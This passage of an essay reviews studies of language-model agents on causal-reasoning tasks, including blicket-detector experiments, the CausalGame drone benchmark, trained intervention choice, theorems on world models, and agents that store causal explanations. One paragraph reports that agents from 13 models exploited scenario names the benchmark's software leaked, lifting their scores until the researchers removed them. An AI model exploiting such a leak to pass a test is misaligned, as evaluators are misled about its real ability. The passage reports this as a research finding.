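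With eight objects and two possible rules, there are 512 possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues compared the models with two programs, one that always made the most informative move and one that moved at random. The first program found the answer every time under both rules. Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse under the rule that required every blicket than under the other rule, and some narrowed down the possibilities more slowly than the random program. When the researchers gave the models the first program's results, all of them improved under the harder rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score.

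Adults also tend to assume that any one blicket is enough, while four-year-olds more readily accept the other rule when the evidence favours it. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up the assumption from text written by adults, but did not test this. If they are right, the models inherited a general expectation about how causes combine, which misled them about a machine nobody had described. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by having a model list many possible explanations, treat them all as equally likely and choose moves to rule them out.

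These results are now out of date. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the plain version of both rules in every run, so the researchers had to design harder versions. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from 2025 with adults who ran their own tests on four objects, two of them blickets. The table shows how many found both the rule and the blickets.

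| | Every blicket needed | Any blicket enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The models lag behind the best human explorers under the harder rule, but Samiei and colleagues, who emphasise this gap, chose those people for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Its 24 trials are weaker evidence than they look, because it saw only six arrangements, four times each, with the randomness in its answers set to a minimum.

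The adults learned more from their own tests than from other people's. When every blicket was necessary, 69 percent of those who ran their own tests picked the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched a recording of someone else's tests. Another group chose tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 percent of them succeeded. So a person who inherits all of another's evidence may still learn less from it than that person did, perhaps because the tests don't bear on the questions they have in mind.

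### Drones that don't come back

*CausalGame* is harder than the blicket machine, which has no hidden causes and always shows its results. An agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it can examine only the ones that return. Then it submits a final design, and the researchers fly a simulated fleet of 1,000.

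This can mislead. Suppose storms break half the antennas, and enemies find drones by the antenna's signal. 80 percent of drones with a broken antenna return, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If 1,000 drones set out, 400 return with a broken antenna and 200 with a working one. Two thirds of the returning drones have a broken antenna, so the antenna seems to need more protection. But protecting every antenna would lower survival from 60 to 40 percent, and survival would rise to 80 percent if every antenna broke.

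The models had almost certainly read about this kind of mistake. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that damage on returning bombers shows where a plane can be hit and still get home, and textbooks often retell the story. But few agents applied the lesson. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models in 14 scenarios, some with misleading records like these and some with a hidden common cause or noisy measurements.

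| Design chosen by | Drones that survived |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows the hidden equations | 78–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best model | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 67.8% |
| Language models shown the results of random experiments | 57.5% |
| Chance | 52.0% |
| Nobody (the starting design) | 49.0% |

Part of the gap between the models and the optimum comes from chance rather than poor reasoning. An agent that sends out 20 drones with a true survival rate of 70 percent may easily see anywhere from 50 to 90 percent return. Even an ideal experimenter with 200 drones would probably fall short of someone who knew the equations. Biased records also hurt performance, since agents that could run experiments improved from 63.8 to 72.5 percent on average when Chen and colleagues removed the bias.

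Being able to experiment did not reliably help either. With the biased records, models that had to submit a design after one look at the data averaged 65.4 percent, slightly more than those that ran experiments. GPT-5.5 gained about seven points from experimenting and some other models lost points, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. This suggests that a system trained on a lot of text needs more than the opportunity to act. In nearly three quarters of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, agents tried at most two settings for at least one part. In about a tenth of the sessions, they found a suitable antenna setting and then abandoned it.

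Chen and colleagues also had three other language models grade each agent's written explanation. Only 5 to 7 percent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on this part, and an agent could have had good reasons for a good choice but explained them badly. Still, agents that earned credit roughly matched or beat their own trial results in the final test, while the others tended to do worse than in their trials.

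The software accidentally revealed the name of each scenario to the agents, and agents from 13 models repeated the name in their reports. One concluded from a name that conditions would change before the final test. Knowing the name raised survival by 18.5 points on average, until the researchers removed it. The agents learned more from a few words by someone who understood the system than from up to ten batches of their own drones. The study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger models.

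### Training a model to experiment

The models in *CausalGame* had no special training for the task. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose experiments. For each system, they told the model which variables affect which, but not how. At each step the model proposed four interventions, such as setting one variable to 1.3. The training program worked out how much each would improve its estimates of these effects, carried out the best one, and trained the model to prefer it to the worst.

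On systems of five variables, the model's final estimates had a typical total error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a statistical method that chooses the experiment it expects to be most informative. On 30 variables, the model's error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for choosing variables at random, taking them in turn or picking whichever was most uncertain. The model also learned, without being told to, to intervene almost only on the direct causes of variables that have several causes, which is the best strategy in theory.

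Two features of the method helped the model. It was given the causal diagram at the start, which is like telling a healer that severity affects both who takes the bark and who recovers. It also received feedback from the real system on what each of its four proposals would have produced. If only the proposal it carried out counted towards its budget, it received more results than the competing methods.

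Cooper and Velasquez attribute part of the success to what the language model had read. That is plausible for economic data with familiar variable names, but less so for invented systems with variables called X1 and X2. For the invented systems, the model could have inherited at most a general idea of how to experiment, and its improvement during training came from results. In this respect the study supports Silver and Sutton.

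Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, combined inheritance and practice differently. They invented a game, wrote its rules in ordinary language and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents that practised in the simulator by trial and error won about 79 percent of their games. Language models that played from the written rules won about 11 percent, made illegal moves and lost track of the state of the game. This is one small case study, but the written rules evidently contained everything a player needed, and the language models could not make good use of them without practice.

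### What good performance implies

Researchers have also tried to prove that capable agents must have causal models. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody changes its surroundings and tells it what has changed. They prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who knew all its decisions could work out a causal model from them.

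An invented example shows how choices can reveal the probabilities a person acts on. A woman decides each day whether to boil her water. She counts the fuel and trouble of boiling as a loss of 1 and drinking bad water as a loss of 10, so she should boil whenever the chance of bad water is above 10 percent. Somebody tells her that cattle are grazing upstream, and that her bucket came from the stream with probability q and otherwise from a clean spring. She starts boiling once q passes 20 percent. Since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, she is acting as if the stream is bad half of the time.

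Then somebody fences the cattle out and tells her so. She now starts boiling only when q passes 50 percent, which implies that the stream is bad one time in five. An observer who has only seen her choices now knows how much the cattle matter. The observer's figures are correct if her choices are always the best ones, whether or not she could have stated the figures herself, and approximately correct if her choices are only nearly the best.

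The proof requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the circumstances that make it good or bad, just as boiling water in a kitchen doesn't clean the stream. It also requires that no single choice is best in every situation. A woman who boils her water every day will always be safe, so we can't learn anything about cattle from her behaviour. The same was largely true of the English, who boiled their water to make tea.

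Richens and colleagues extended the argument in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) to agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose an agent can try to catch either more than k silver fish in its next hundred casts with the red bait, or k or fewer, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If it chooses the first goal whenever k is 89 or less and the second whenever k is 90 or more, it is acting as if the bait catches silver fish about 90 percent of the time. The longer the goals an agent can reach and the less often it fails, the more accurately its choices reveal how its surroundings respond to its actions. An agent that is good only at reaching immediate goals need not contain a model of those responses.

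The theorems don't show how the agent got its model. Both proofs start with a competent agent and derive the model from its choices, so they apply equally whether the agent learned by trial and error, read a description or had the probabilities typed in by a programmer. Only the causal hierarchy theorem limits how the agent could have got its model, by ruling out learning from observation alone without further assumptions.

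The theorems apply only to agents that cope with a wide enough range of changes or goals, so they also don't show that current language models contain good causal models of everything they deal with. Most agents in *CausalGame* did not cope with hidden causes. A model could meet the condition in a familiar area but not elsewhere.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

A culture can discover more than any of its members if each generation starts from what the last one found. Jonathan Cook and colleagues, in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), tested whether artificial agents can do this. Their agents learned by reinforcement, and each new generation could both watch an agent from the previous one and explore for itself. In one version, each generation was an already trained agent making a fresh attempt at an unfamiliar task and keeping what it learned in short-term memory.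 In the other, each generation was a new network trained from scratch.

Performance rose over the generations in both versions, as long as training balanced watching with independent exploration. The chains also did better than single agents with the same total experience, a comparison the wheel experiments lacked. Cook's agents passed on only their behaviour, as the man with the better bow did for his nephew, so later agents could inherit a good way to act without an explanation of why it worked.

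Wu and Lu (2026), in *CauProphet*, built an agent that stores causal explanations and uses them in later tasks, when it no longer has access to the original evidence. The agent runs on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each proposed cause it records the conditions under which the effect holds and how strongly the evidence supports it. Each new finding adds to or subtracts from a running total L, and the probability that the causal claim is true is

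p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose a claim starts with log-odds L = 0, a probability of 50 percent, and each finding moves L by 1, up if it supports the claim and down if it counts against it. After three findings in favour and one against, L is 2 and the probability is 88 percent. The growers who told their successors how sure they were about the moon accumulated evidence in the same way. The sum is right only if the findings are independent and correctly weighted, and the language model itself chooses the weights. If several findings come from the same mistake, the agent will become too confident.

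Wu and Lu tested the agent on share-price research in two studies, one covering 2014 to 2016 and the other 2017 to 2019. Each study had six periods, and in each one the agent wrote a formula to rank shares by their expected next-day returns, then saw how well it had done. At one stage its explanation was that shares with unusually low trading volume tend to rise. Later results showed that this worked better in some periods than in others, so the agent added that qualification to its explanation and used it to revise the formula. The fishing players had no chance to do this because they never saw their world change.

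The agent's rankings agreed with actual returns 25.4 percent better than those of an agent that kept ordinary notes. In a separate test, the two kinds of agent searched the same historical data five times. The agent with ordinary notes settled on the same formula and scored 4.191 every time, while the one with causal explanations kept testing alternatives and improved from 4.213 to 4.820. Inheriting ordinary notes seems to have discouraged exploration, as a complete lesson did for the preschoolers, while inheriting comparisons gave the agent an investigation to continue.

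This is a small advantage in a field where luck plays a large part. The share prices also predate the language model's training, so its training data may have covered those years, although that would have helped both kinds of agent. Wu and Lu also had the agent forecast 24 real events as news about them came in. Its top answer was right 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for a baseline agent without the stored explanations. In all these tests the agent inherited only its own earlier findings, written down by the same language model.
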